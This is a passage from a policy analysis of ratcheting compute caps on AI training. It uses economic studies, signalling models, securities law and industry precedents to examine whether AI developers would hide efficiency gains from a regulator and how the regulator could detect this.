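People also have no reason to hide good performance if nobody acts on it. Cardella and Depew cite a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri in which most participants openly revealed whether they were highly productive. They had little to fear, because the participants playing planners rarely set stricter quotas for productive workers. But in a 1999 experiment, Cooper and colleagues found a ratchet effect among both students and managers of Chinese companies. Many of those playing efficient firms produced less at first to avoid a tougher target later.

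People may still benefit from performing well even if their employer then raises their targets. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) used nine annual surveys of managers, from 2011 to 2019. As in earlier research, good performance led to higher targets, but the managers then described the new targets as easier to reach. Their employers had apparently raised targets by less than performance had improved. Matejka and colleagues concluded that the ratchet effect was not undermining these managers' incentives.

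Their result was stronger where employers could make credible long-term promises, as ratchet-effect theory predicts. More surprisingly, it was also stronger where successful managers knew more than their employers about future performance. Employers may have been generous to these managers because they could not easily tell how much more to demand. A compute regulator that was equally generous would weaken the cap.

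Trust may help where promises are hard to write down. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes a study by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill in which trust kept employees working hard after they had met their targets. The article gives the example of accountants who could finish a monthly task in ten hours but fear that ten hours will become the new standard, even for months when something goes wrong. The same thing happened at the brick plant. A developer could trust a compute regulator not to cut the cap by more than an efficiency gain justified, or not to treat one unusually successful training run as normal, but it could hardly expect the regulator to leave the cap unchanged.

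### Would an AI developer behave like these workers?

Ratchet effects were strongest where people could see that good results would lead to stricter targets later, expected to still be there to face them, and knew more about their own abilities than their supervisors did. The table compares these conditions in several settings with those of a developer under a ratcheting cap.

| Setting | Effect of a good result | How long it lasted | What the supervisor could see | Holding back |
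|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet factories | Higher plan, sometimes above the new level | Later annual plans | Output, but not full capacity | Widespread, amount unknown |
| Roy's machine shop | Lower price per piece | As long as the job continued | Finished pieces, but not possible speed | Routine |
| Cardella and Depew's individual workers | Pay per envelope halved | One more period | Finished envelopes | 15% less output |
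| Macartney's schools | Higher target for the same pupils | Until the pupils left | Test scores, but not effort | Scores lower by about 5% of a standard deviation |
| Abeler and colleagues' warehouse | Higher target rate, under a complicated rule | Later work on the task | Speed, but not the task's difficulty | 0.1 to 1% less output |
| AI developer under a ratcheting cap | Lower compute limit | Every later run at the limit | Reported operations and released models | Unknown |

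A developer's position is closest to the brick plant's, because the regulator would try to take back most or all of any gain it learned about. The developer would also understand the rule and know its own methods far better than the regulator could, and all these conditions favour holding back.

The time horizons are harder to compare. Roy's operators could keep the price of a job high for as long as they all held back. A lower cap could restrict a developer for years, but hiding a gain would protect it only until the gain was detected.

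The regulator would also have evidence that most of these supervisors lacked. In Roy's shop, the company could count finished pieces but could not tell how many more an operator might have made. A released model, by contrast, gives at least a rough indication of how efficiently the developer trained it.

None of the effect sizes can be applied to AI developers. A 15% fall in envelope stuffing doesn't imply that developers would hide 15% of their gains. The teachers and warehouse workers also had far less money at stake than a developer whose largest training run could shrink by two thirds.

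### Working less and hiding a method

Most people in these studies held back by doing less work. The envelope stuffers who stopped at 29 gained some spare minutes and a better rate later, but they had no extra envelopes to sell. Roy's operators gained free time and protected their future pay, while the company lost the extra pieces. Similarly, a developer that cut its efficiency research to avoid a lower cap would have no better method to use, and its researchers would probably lose skill, as the envelope stuffers did.

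A developer that hides a better method can still use it, and its researchers can build on what they learned. The Soviet case comes closest to this, because managers could use hidden stocks to get through a shortage or trade them with other factories for supplies they lacked. But they couldn't openly sell what a hidden machine produced without revealing the machine.

The studies mostly measured lost output, so they are fairly direct evidence that a developer might put less effort into efficiency research if it expected the regulator to offset any gains with a stricter cap. They are weaker evidence of whether a developer would use a gain and lie about it. That could bring a larger profit but also a penalty, whereas an envelope stuffer who stopped early broke no rule.

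A regulator could partly tell whether developers were hiding efficiency gains or doing less research by comparing the gains they reported with the performance of the best models trained at the compute limit. If reported gains fall after the cap takes effect and those models stop improving, developers have probably cut back their research or run out of ideas. If reported gains fall but the models keep improving, someone is probably using methods the regulator doesn't know about.

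## Can a developer tell investors one thing and the regulator another?

Roy's machine operators had no reason to look fast, but an AI developer under a ratcheting cap would like investors to believe in its efficiency gains and the regulator to doubt them. Whether it can convince investors without also convincing the regulator depends largely on whether both hear the same statement.

### One statement, two audiences

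*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models this problem. Someone who knows a fact talks to two listeners, each of whom then chooses an action. The talk is "cheap", meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by talking, the words bind nobody and the listeners can't check them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is either efficient, meaning it has found a threefold efficiency gain, or ordinary. An investor decides whether to pay a high price for its shares, and a regulator decides whether to cut its cap by a factor of three. As in the earlier base case, the cut costs either type $220 million. A high share price is worth $300 million to the efficient developer but only $100 million to the ordinary one, because the ordinary developer's next model will soon disappoint its new shareholders.

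| Developer | Gain if the investor believes it is efficient | Loss if the regulator believes it | Net result of a public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | $300 million | $220 million | +$80 million |
| Ordinary | $100 million | $220 million | −$120 million |

A developer talking privately to the investor will claim an efficiency gain whether or not it has one, and in private with the regulator it will deny having one either way, so neither listener learns anything. In public, only a developer that has the gain benefits from claiming it, so both listeners can believe the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because the presence of each audience deters the developer from lying to the other.

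Public claims reliably reveal efficiency gains only if investors' good opinion is worth at least $220 million to an efficient developer and at most $220 million to an ordinary one. In a boom, when a high share price might be worth $400 million to either type, both would claim a gain and nobody should believe them. If it were worth $100 million to both, neither would claim one. A regulator can therefore rely on public claims only when investors reward real gains much more than empty claims.

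A second audience can also keep a developer from telling the first one the truth. Suppose an ordinary developer would lose $20 million by raising money on a promise it can't keep, so an investor can trust a private claim of an efficiency gain. An efficient developer for which a high share price is worth $150 million will tell the investor about its gain in private, but not where the regulator can hear and impose a $220 million loss. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Their example is a company that would speak frankly to the capital market if a potential competitor were not listening.

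In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private is also honest in public. That result depends on having only two types of speaker. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third type and found cases where private talk is informative but public talk is not. Efficiency gains come in many sizes, so the two-type result probably can't be relied on for AI developers.

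### When silence pays

A developer does best of all if investors already think it is efficient and the regulator isn't sure enough to act. In the model, a listener who hears nothing useful acts as if the developer is efficient when

π × x > (1 − π) × y

where π is the probability that the developer is efficient, x is what the listener loses by ignoring a real gain, and y is what it loses by acting on one that doesn't exist. If missing a winner costs an investor three times as much as overpaying for a loser, the investor pays the high price whenever π is above 25%. If the regulator considers a mistaken cut three times as bad as a missed one, it cuts the cap only when π is above 75%. At 50%, an efficient developer that says nothing gets the high share price and keeps its cap. It makes $300 million by staying silent and $80 million by speaking.

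This may be close to the position of a leading AI company, which can persuade investors on reputation without publishing any figure. A little-known startup for which π is 10% has to disclose something to get funded. Challengers advertise efficiency more than leaders do today, and this difference could therefore continue under a cap.

The regulator can change this by acting on weaker evidence. If it cut the cap whenever π was above 40%, silence would cost an ordinary developer a net $120 million, so the developer would tell the regulator that it had no gain. The regulator could believe this, because an efficient developer would give up $80 million by making the same claim.

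Raising money can also reveal information. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a company whose financing contract is visible both to investors and to an outsider, such as a competitor, whose response affects the company's profit. Their main result is that the reasonable outcomes maximise the company's expected profit before it knows its type (here, efficient or ordinary). When investors can't tell the types apart, an efficient company sells its shares for too little and an ordinary one for too much, and these errors cancel out on average. The outsider's response does affect expected profit, so it determines whether the company reveals its type.

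How much developers gain by hiding efficiency from a compute regulator depends largely on what the regulator does when it is unsure who is efficient. Suppose half of developers have a threefold efficiency gain, and the regulator fully offsets every gain it can prove. Developers that reveal the gain then get no extra effective compute. If all developers conceal whether they are efficient and the regulator leaves the cap alone, the efficient half gain $220 million each, an average of $110 million across all developers. If the regulator instead cuts every cap by its best guess, the cut is half of the threefold gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.7. Efficient developers then gain $110 million each and ordinary ones lose $110 million each, so concealment earns nothing on average, though a developer that already knows it is efficient would still prefer to hide it.

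### Companies that faced investors and a regulator

Companies have long had to choose between reporting high profits to shareholders and low profits to the government. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American companies kept using "first in, first out" accounting, even though it raised their taxes. Suppose a shop bought one lamp for $10 and later an identical one for $15, then sold one for $20. Under "first in, first out" it reports a profit of $10. Under "last in, first out" it reports a profit of $5 and pays half as much tax. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that companies kept "first in, first out" because they wanted the stock market to see higher profits. They couldn't easily report the higher profit to shareholders and the lower one to the government, because American tax law requires a company that uses "last in, first out" for its taxes to use it in its reports to shareholders too.

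When the US International Trade Commission decides whether imports have harmed an industry, it considers the industry's profits. Companies that want import protection therefore have a reason to report lower earnings. In *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, Jones (1991) tested whether 23 companies in five industries did so while the commission was investigating.

Jones looked at accruals, the part of reported profit that doesn't come from cash received or paid that year. Managers have some freedom over accruals. For example, if they decide that customers will probably fail to pay $10 million they owe, the company's profit falls by $10 million but its cash doesn't change. Jones used each company's earlier accounts to predict its normal accruals from the change in its sales and the size of its plant and equipment, and treated any difference from the prediction as the managers'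 choice. In the year of the investigation, these choices lowered reported profit by a statistically significant amount.

The sample was small. Companies that ask for protection are also often in trouble, and a slump can produce unusual accruals without any manipulation, for example when a company writes down inventory it can't sell. Still, the study suggests that managers can care enough about a regulator's decision to report worse results in accounts that investors also read. Shareholders might not mind, since they would benefit from a tariff too.

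Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, tested the conflict between the two audiences more directly. Companies that accused foreign rivals of selling at unfairly low prices also understated their earnings, but they did so less when they were raising money from shareholders or lenders. Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff* adds that privately held companies understated more than listed ones, which must worry about share prices and analysts. Companies choose when to raise money and whether to list, so other differences between them may explain part of these results. If AI developers behaved similarly, a compute regulator would have more reason to suspect a private company with patient owners than one about to sell shares.

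Investors may also learn to interpret what a company tells its regulator. Chile caps the prices that electricity distributors charge and reviews the caps every four years. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, found that the companies' reported costs fell as a share of revenue after price caps began. From 1989, though, these costs fell sharply after each review and rose again around the next one. High costs during a review can justify higher prices for the next four years. If the regulator fully accepts an extra $1 million of yearly costs, the company can collect an extra $4 million before the following review.

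Di Tella and Dyck then compared the companies' quarterly cost announcements with the movement of their share prices. They estimated the costs that an investor who ignored the review calendar would have expected from each company. Costs above that estimate normally lowered share returns, but during reviews they raised them. Investors apparently expected the regulator to respond to higher costs by allowing higher prices. The effects became smaller over time. The results fit strategic reporting, but they don't show whether companies exaggerated their costs or really spent more in review years.

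Investors in an AI developer could do the same calculation under a ratcheting cap. With full pass-through, a disclosed gain makes training cheaper but doesn't let the developer train a better model. Informed investors would pay for that saving and for any sign of talented researchers, but for little else. Advertising a gain may therefore be worth much less under a cap than it is today, and a developer's shares could even rise when it reports disappointing efficiency.

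### What a company must tell its investors

Securities law restricts what a developer can tell investors more than it requires disclosure. In the United States, the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by omitting a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule also covers private share sales, so a startup could break it by falsely telling a venture capital fund that it had achieved a fiftyfold efficiency gain.

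In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that a company doesn't violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements just by leaving out information, even if another regulation required the company to disclose it. The omission has to make something the company did say misleading. A developer is therefore usually safe under this rule if it tells investors nothing about training efficiency, but not if it finds a threefold gain and then says its methods haven't improved.

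A company that sells shares to the public must disclose more. Its registration statement, called an S-1 for most American companies, must describe the business, its main risks and any known trends likely to affect its results. Investors can sue if it omits required information. But these requirements cover what matters to the business, and they don't require the company to report the number of operations in a training run or reveal a secret method. Hong Kong law also requires a listed company to disclose inside information promptly, but exempts trade secrets that the company keeps confidential.

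Hiding a gain from the compute regulator could make it unlawful to keep the gain from investors, even where that silence would otherwise be lawful. Suppose a developer states in its prospectus that it complies with the cap's reporting rules, or warns that the regulator "may" lower its limit if training methods improve. If the developer is hiding a threefold gain, the compliance statement is false and the warning presents an existing problem as a possibility. In 2021, a US appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over a similar warning. Google had found a privacy flaw in its social network, but Alphabet's filings still treated such problems as hypothetical. A developer could avoid the issue by saying nothing about compliance, but it would be very odd to leave the rule that limits its largest product out of a prospectus.

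### What AI companies' filings reveal

Some AI companies now make statements under these rules. Anthropic first filed a confidential draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In its public notice, it said little more than that it had filed the draft, might go public after the SEC's review, and hadn't set the number or price of the shares. Companies write such notices narrowly because American law restricts publicity before a share sale. The public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26.

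*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, a task costs customers 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. The saving could come from a lower price per token, shorter answers or fewer failed attempts. For example, a 25% lower price and 20% fewer tokens would together cut the cost by 40%. The claim gives investors a reason to expect sales, but it doesn't state how much computation it took to train either model, so a regulator couldn't use it to calculate a gain in training efficiency.

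Spending figures don't settle the question either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, alongside revenue of $16.286 billion. At MIRI's rough price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, $8.945 billion would buy about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. But Anthropic also had to serve customers and run experiments, so the total doesn't show how large its final training runs were. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that a November filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Investors can learn from these commitments how much computing Anthropic expects to buy, but not how well it will use it.

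MiniMax and Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported their spending on research and computing in their prospectuses. These figures are useful for comparing budgets, but they are weak evidence of efficiency. A company's computing bill can fall because it found a better method, negotiated a lower price for chips or ran fewer experiments.

A filing can still contain hints. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A regulator might reasonably expect a company with that plan to become more efficient at training, though the plan contains no figure that could go into a formula. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants to claim a large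 mission while sounding like a normal business. This is one reader's judgement, but a company might make that sort of compromise when investors and policymakers will read the same document.

A regulator that found no training figures in a prospectus would have weak grounds for suspicion. Some people made a similar inference when Anthropic's October filing didn't include its third-quarter results, and accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz rejects the accusation because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and full accounts take time to prepare.

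### Telling investors in private

A developer that wants credit for an efficiency gain without publishing it can show the evidence to a few investors under a confidentiality agreement. A private company can do this before a funding round. A listed American company has less freedom, because Regulation Fair Disclosure generally requires it to publish material information that it gives to analysts or shareholders. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, but they usually can't trade on it, so the briefing doesn't affect the share price until the information becomes public.

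A developer that can brief investors privately loses less by hiding an efficiency gain from the regulator. In the earlier base case, hiding a gain costs $150 million, including $100 million of lost advertising value. If $60 million of that advertising value comes from investors and the developer can get all of it in private, hiding costs only $90 million. With a pass-through of one half, hiding is worth $110 million, so a developer that would have disclosed the gain now conceals it.

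However, the investors also learn that the company is hiding the gain from the regulator, and that their investment could lose value if the regulator finds out. They may demand a lower price or refuse to invest. Telling them also adds to the number of people who could report the company. If ten investors and advisers join the 30 employees in the earlier example, and each is as likely to report as an employee, the yearly chance of at least one report rises from 45% to 55%. A briefing also tends to leave a record in slides, emails and test results.

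### Could a regulator use investor statements as evidence?

A compute regulator could read a developer's prospectus, and a specific claim there would deserve more weight than one in a press release, because the company's lawyers have checked it and investors can sue if it is false. A company is more likely to be sued for exaggerating its efficiency than for understating it, so a stated threefold gain would be fairly good evidence of a gain at least that large. A vague phrase such as "industry-leading efficiency" would be very weak evidence, since courts usually treat such praise as too general to sue over.

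A developer could even give investors and the regulator different specific figures without either being false. It might tell investors that its training costs had fallen by 60%, a 2.5-fold improvement, and tell the regulator that it had made a 1.25-fold efficiency gain. Both statements would be true if the developer paid half as much per operation and needed 20% fewer operations. The regulator would need this breakdown before it could accuse the developer of misreporting.

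Private statements would be more revealing but harder to get. The regulator would need a legal power to demand them, cooperation from a securities regulator, or a tip from someone who attended the briefing. Shareholder lawsuits sometimes make internal documents public, though often years later, when the gain would no longer be worth hiding. Di Tella and Dyck suggest that regulators could also use stock market information. If a developer's shares rose sharply after it reported poor efficiency, the regulator could ask whether investors expected a looser cap or knew something the regulator didn't. But as Taboga's study of DeepSeek and Moonshot showed, other news often moves AI shares at the same time.

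If the regulator lowered the cap automatically whenever a developer claimed an efficiency gain to investors, developers would stop putting figures in their filings. Investors would then lose information that the regulator could also have used as evidence. The regulator would do better to treat a surprising claim as a reason to inspect the training records. An inspection takes some of an honest developer's time but doesn't by itself reduce the compute it may use.

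## Do rivals make a developer more or less willing to hide a gain?

A developer that hides an efficiency gain can train a better model than the regulator meant to allow. If it reports the gain, the regulator may lower the cap, but a lower cap holds back its competitors too. A developer that mainly wants to stay ahead of them may therefore lose very little by reporting the gain, as long as they don't learn the method.

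### Two developers under one cap

Suppose two developers train under a common cap of 10^25 FLOP, and one of them, the discoverer, finds a threefold efficiency gain. The regulator fully offsets any gain it learns about. The table shows the effective compute of each developer's largest legal training run.

| What happens | Cap (FLOP) | Discoverer (effective FLOP) | Rival (effective FLOP) | Discoverer's lead |
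|---|---|---|---|---|
| The discoverer hides the gain | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Threefold |
| It discloses the gain but not the method | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Threefold |
| It discloses the gain and the rival learns the method | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^25 | None |
| The rival learns the method and neither tells the regulator | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | None |

Lowering the cap cuts both developers' effective compute by the same factor, so the lead depends only on whether the rival has the method. A developer that cares only about its lead therefore has a reason to hide the method but not the gain. It would disclose the gain if advertising it brought even a small benefit.

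Most developers would also care how good their own model is. In the base case of the earlier decision rule, hiding a threefold gain was worth $220 million and cost $150 million. If half of the $220 million depends on the model's own quality and half on its lead over rivals, disclosure puts only $110 million at risk. That is less than the cost of hiding, so the developer discloses. It hides the gain only if more than about 68% of the value comes from the model's own quality.

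That share probably varies by market. Pilz and colleagues name algorithmic trading, litigation and entertainment as areas where a small advantage over competitors can bring a large reward. A company that uses a model to write software, by contrast, benefits from a more capable one even if its competitors have it too.

New models also compete with old ones, which the table leaves out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models. If customers already have a model trained with 10^25 effective FLOP, a discoverer that discloses its gain can offer them nothing better, even though it is three times ahead of its rival's next model. A ratcheting cap would put every developer in this position if it works as intended and keeps new models from passing a fixed level. A model's absolute quality may therefore matter more under a cap than it does today, which would give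 developers more reason to hide gains.

Disclosing a gain may also help the rival find the method, just as the release of o1 helped other developers build reasoning models. The discoverer could tell the regulator in confidence, but if the regulator then suddenly cuts the common cap to a third, every developer can guess that somebody has found a threefold gain.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the rival catches up. Suppose again that half of the value comes from the lead, and that the rival will copy the method only if it hears about the gain. The discoverer then benefits from hiding the gain if the rival would catch up in less than about seven and a half months. Catching up includes training a new model, which Epoch AI estimates takes about three months even for a company that already knows the method. However, if the discoverer hides its gain from the regulator but releases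 a much better model, competitors can see that an improvement is possible, so hiding protects less of the lead than this calculation suggests.

### A separate cap for each developer

A common cap can hurt developers that have found no efficiency gains. In the example, the rival loses two thirds of its compute because of another developer's discovery. A regulator might therefore prefer to set each developer's cap according to its own efficiency.

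With separate caps, disclosing the gain lowers the discoverer's limit to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the rival's stays at 10^25. Both can then train a model with 10^25 effective FLOP, so disclosure eliminates the discoverer's lead even if the method stays secret. Hiding the gain is again worth the full $220 million, regardless of how the developer divides that value between quality and lead. The discoverer could even fall behind if the rival later copies the method without telling the regulator, because the rival would then have 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP, three times as much as the discoverer.

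Separate caps also change what a rival would do if it suspected a hidden gain. Under a common cap, reporting the discoverer would reduce the rival's own compute by two thirds, so the rival might well keep quiet. Under separate caps, a report would leave the rival's compute unchanged and could remove its competitor's advantage. The regulator would receive more tips, but some would be false.

A common cap based on average efficiency would reduce the penalty for disclosure while preserving the discoverer's lead. If the regulator averaged the two developers' efficiency on a logarithmic scale, the cap would fall to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving the discoverer with 1.7 × 10^25 effective FLOP and the rival with 5.8 × 10^24. With ten developers, disclosure would lower the cap by only about 10%, so the discoverer would have little reason to hide the gain. However, its next model could use 2.7 times as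 much effective compute as the regulator wanted to permit.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets common thresholds, but it could work partly like a system of separate caps. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must give written approval for each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and either side can demand changes. If inspectors held an unusually efficient developer to smaller runs than its competitors, that developer would have the same reason to hide its efficiency as it would under its own cap.

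### Companies that wanted stricter rules

Some companies have lobbied for stricter rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more than them. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) gives the example of Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then pressed for tougher energy standards.

In Puller's model, a regulator announces a pollution standard, companies decide how much to spend on finding cheaper ways to meet it, the regulator revises the standard after seeing the results, and the companies then compete for customers. A company that innovates leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises the company's own future costs (the ratchet effect). But the stricter standard also raises competitors' costs, and by more if they have not innovated.

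In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist facing a regulator that is free to revise the standard does not innovate. The regulator achieves 83% of the greatest possible improvement in social welfare, compared with 98% if it can commit to a standard in advance. With two competing companies, it achieves 99% without commitment. Neither company can safely hold back, because the other might innovate and leave it facing a standard it can meet only at great expense.

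This benefit of competition depends on companies keeping their methods secret. When a fifth of each company's technology spills over to its competitor, innovation in the example falls by a quarter, and when four fifths spills over, it stops completely. Leading AI developers guard their training methods, which would help preserve the incentive to innovate, but methods can still spread when researchers change jobs or competitors study each other's models.

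Puller's results come from chosen numbers and simple cost formulas, and Puller warns that different numbers or formulas could change the results. The regulator in the model sees everything the companies do, so the model addresses whether a developer with competitors would look for efficiency gains, and only indirectly whether it would hide them.

A compute cap also differs from the standard in Puller's model because lowering a common cap reduces every developer's effective compute by the same factor, whereas a stricter standard can hurt one company much more than another. An equal cut can still have unequal effects if customers ignore models below a certain quality. Suppose they ignore models trained with less than 5 × 10^24 effective FLOP. If the discoverer discloses its threefold gain and the cap falls by the same factor, its largest run still reaches 10^25 effective FLOP. The rival's largest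 run reaches only 3.3 × 10^24, so only the discoverer can sell new models.

A developer in that position might even exaggerate its gain. If it truthfully reported a 1.5-fold gain, the rival could still use 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a model it could sell. If the developer claimed a 2.1-fold gain and the regulator believed it, the cap would fall to about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The rival would drop out, while the developer could still train a model with 7.1 × 10^24 effective FLOP.

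#### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the best-known company to support limits on its own product. CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. DuPont opposed regulation for years and largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. But in 1986 it supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It then supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, and later announced that it would begin its own phase-out a year early.

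Puller cites analysts who think DuPont wanted to win back a market that smaller producers had entered. DuPont spent more than $400 million on alternatives, and most smaller producers were far behind. The head of the United Nations Environment Programme said the difficulties in the treaty negotiations were "all who was going to gain an edge over who" and had nothing to do with the environment.

The timing of DuPont's decisions also fits other explanations. In early March 1988, six months after governments signed the protocol, DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over much of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. A company that wanted a ban purely for profit is unlikely to have argued against one three weeks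 earlier. American producers also feared that their own government would restrict CFCs while European competitors kept making them, so even a company with no lead in substitutes had reason to prefer a worldwide rule.

All of these motives could have influenced DuPont, and the public record can't show how much each one mattered. In any case, DuPont had less to lose than an AI developer would. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell their replacements. A compute cap would restrict an AI developer's main product, and the developer would have no unrestricted substitute to sell.

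#### Unocal's petrol

Puller also describes how the oil company Unocal told its regulator about a discovery but hid a related patent application. Unocal applied for the patent, on cleaner petrol, in 1990. The next year it showed California's air regulator that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of their fuel. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's formula. In 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, Unocal announced that it would charge other refiners for using its invention, and courts awarded it 5.75 cents per gallon from those that infringed the patent.

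The Federal Trade Commission accused Unocal of deceiving the regulator. The case ended without a final ruling in 2005, when Chevron bought Unocal and agreed to stop enforcing the patents.

A developer could try something similar under a ratcheting cap. It could report a threefold gain, wait for the cap to fall, and then offer to license the method to competitors that could no longer train a useful model without it. The regulator would have accurate information about the gain, but the developer would have reported it to earn licence fees.

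*For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, finds that companies sometimes seek stricter rules for their own products by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. This suggests that such behaviour extends beyond a few famous cases. A compute regulator should therefore be as careful with a developer that volunteers a large gain as with one that reports none.

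### Does competition stop companies from holding back?

The most direct test of whether competition removes the ratchet effect is a laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues. They modelled a relationship over several periods between a firm and a worker whose ability the firm can't see, then had people play both roles. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition and nearly disappeared with it, whether the market favoured firms or workers.

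A firm can replace a worker who produces little if other workers are available, and a worker can leave a firm that demands too much if other employers are available. A regulator and the developers it oversees have no such alternatives under a worldwide cap. If each country set its own cap, an efficient developer could disclose its gain and then move to a country that promised not to act on it. This would weaken the ratchet effect, but it would also make the caps less able to restrain developers.

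Competition could still discourage hiding in another way, because hiding a gain protects a developer only if everyone else with the same gain hides it too. Suppose two developers independently find the same threefold gain, and each cares only about its own model's quality. In the base case, if both hide the gain, each protects $220 million and faces an expected penalty of $50 million, for a net benefit of $170 million. A developer that discloses gets $100 million from advertising. If one hides while the other discloses, the cap falls anyway, and the one that hid still faces the expected penalty and gets no publicity.

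Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Hiding the gain is the better choice only if a developer thinks the other is at least 68% likely to hide it too. With more rivals, it is less likely that all of them will hide it. If each rival that has the gain is 90% likely to hide it, independently of the others, hiding is the better choice with three such rivals (a 73% chance that all of them hide it) but not with four (66%).

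### Agreeing to stay silent

Developers could make it safer to hide efficiency gains by agreeing to keep quiet about them. The US Justice Department accused car makers of something close to this in January 1969, when it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association.

According to the complaint, the companies had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They had allegedly agreed to share patents without royalties and to introduce new equipment only on a common date. The complaint listed three agreements to delay. In one, they allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 models to install a device nationwide that reduced fumes from the engine's crankcase, although they could have done so a year earlier and some of them were willing to. In another, they allegedly tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the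 1967 models.

The government never proved any of this in court. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled later in 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing, and the judge made no factual findings. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about them. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards and required the companies to license their existing patents free of charge.

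The dispute over exhaust controls shows how an outsider can upset an arrangement among companies to mislead regulators, though the case can't show that the car makers had one. In 1964 California approved exhaust devices from independent manufacturers, so the state could require controls on 1966 models. The car makers then said they could meet that date with their own equipment. Similarly, if the leading AI developers all reported slow progress in efficiency, a startup such as Magic that advertised a large gain would make their reports hard to believe.

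A later European case is firmer evidence that car makers can collude over clean technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. All three admitted taking part. Daimler paid no fine because it had told the Commission about the cartel.

Joint research can reduce competition without any secret agreement. Puller warns that companies can use a joint venture to hold back innovation if all their research goes through it, but that this is harder when members also do their own research. Car makers and oil companies set up a joint project on cleaner petrol in 1989, but one member, Unocal, developed its patented formula separately. AI developers that pooled their efficiency research under a cap would create a similar risk, because they would all know about each gain and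 all would lose compute if any of them reported it.

### Governments as rivals

Under an international treaty, governments also have to decide whether to reveal a gain. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a government to report a developer's planned run to the treaty's technical body if the run exceeds 10^22 FLOP. A government could therefore help a developer hide a gain, or learn of one that the developer would have preferred to keep secret.

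If a government mainly wants its developers to stay ahead, the two-developer example suggests that it should reveal the gain and protect the method. The draft makes the method hard to protect, because the report must include all the training code and data. The technical body shares information about declared runs with both the United States and China, and inspectors from both countries check that the code uses only approved techniques. Inspectors are not allowed to take data away, and the technical body must protect what it sees against copying, but an expert who has read the code may remember the idea. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

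An American developer that declared its method might give up its lead over Chinese competitors as well as some of its compute. The US government would then have a national interest in helping to conceal the gain. It could describe the developer's data centre as important to national security, since the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. The technical body would have reason to object, because Scher and colleagues expect data centres that once trained leading models to need closer monitoring than others.

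#### Using the veto

The American or Chinese government could also protect its developers openly by vetoing a lower threshold. It could not immediately block an emergency cut, but a developer could postpone its next large run until the thirty days ran out.

A veto would protect the other country's developers just as much. Suppose an American developer has a threefold gain and China suspects it. A full cut would reduce the American developer's effective compute from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP, and its Chinese rival's from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. China would have to decide whether to accept a less capable Chinese model in exchange for a less capable American one. If it cared only about the relative gap, it would be indifferent. If it wanted the economic benefits of better models, it might veto a cut meant to restrain the United States. It would have a clear reason to approve the cut only if it feared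 what a model trained with 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP could do, whoever built it.

The earlier decision rule also implies that a developer is more willing to disclose a gain when a veto is likely. If each of the two governments independently has a 50% chance of vetoing a proposed cut, the cut passes a quarter of the time, and hiding the gain is worth only $55 million in the base case. The regulator would then know how efficient training had become but would usually be unable to act on it.

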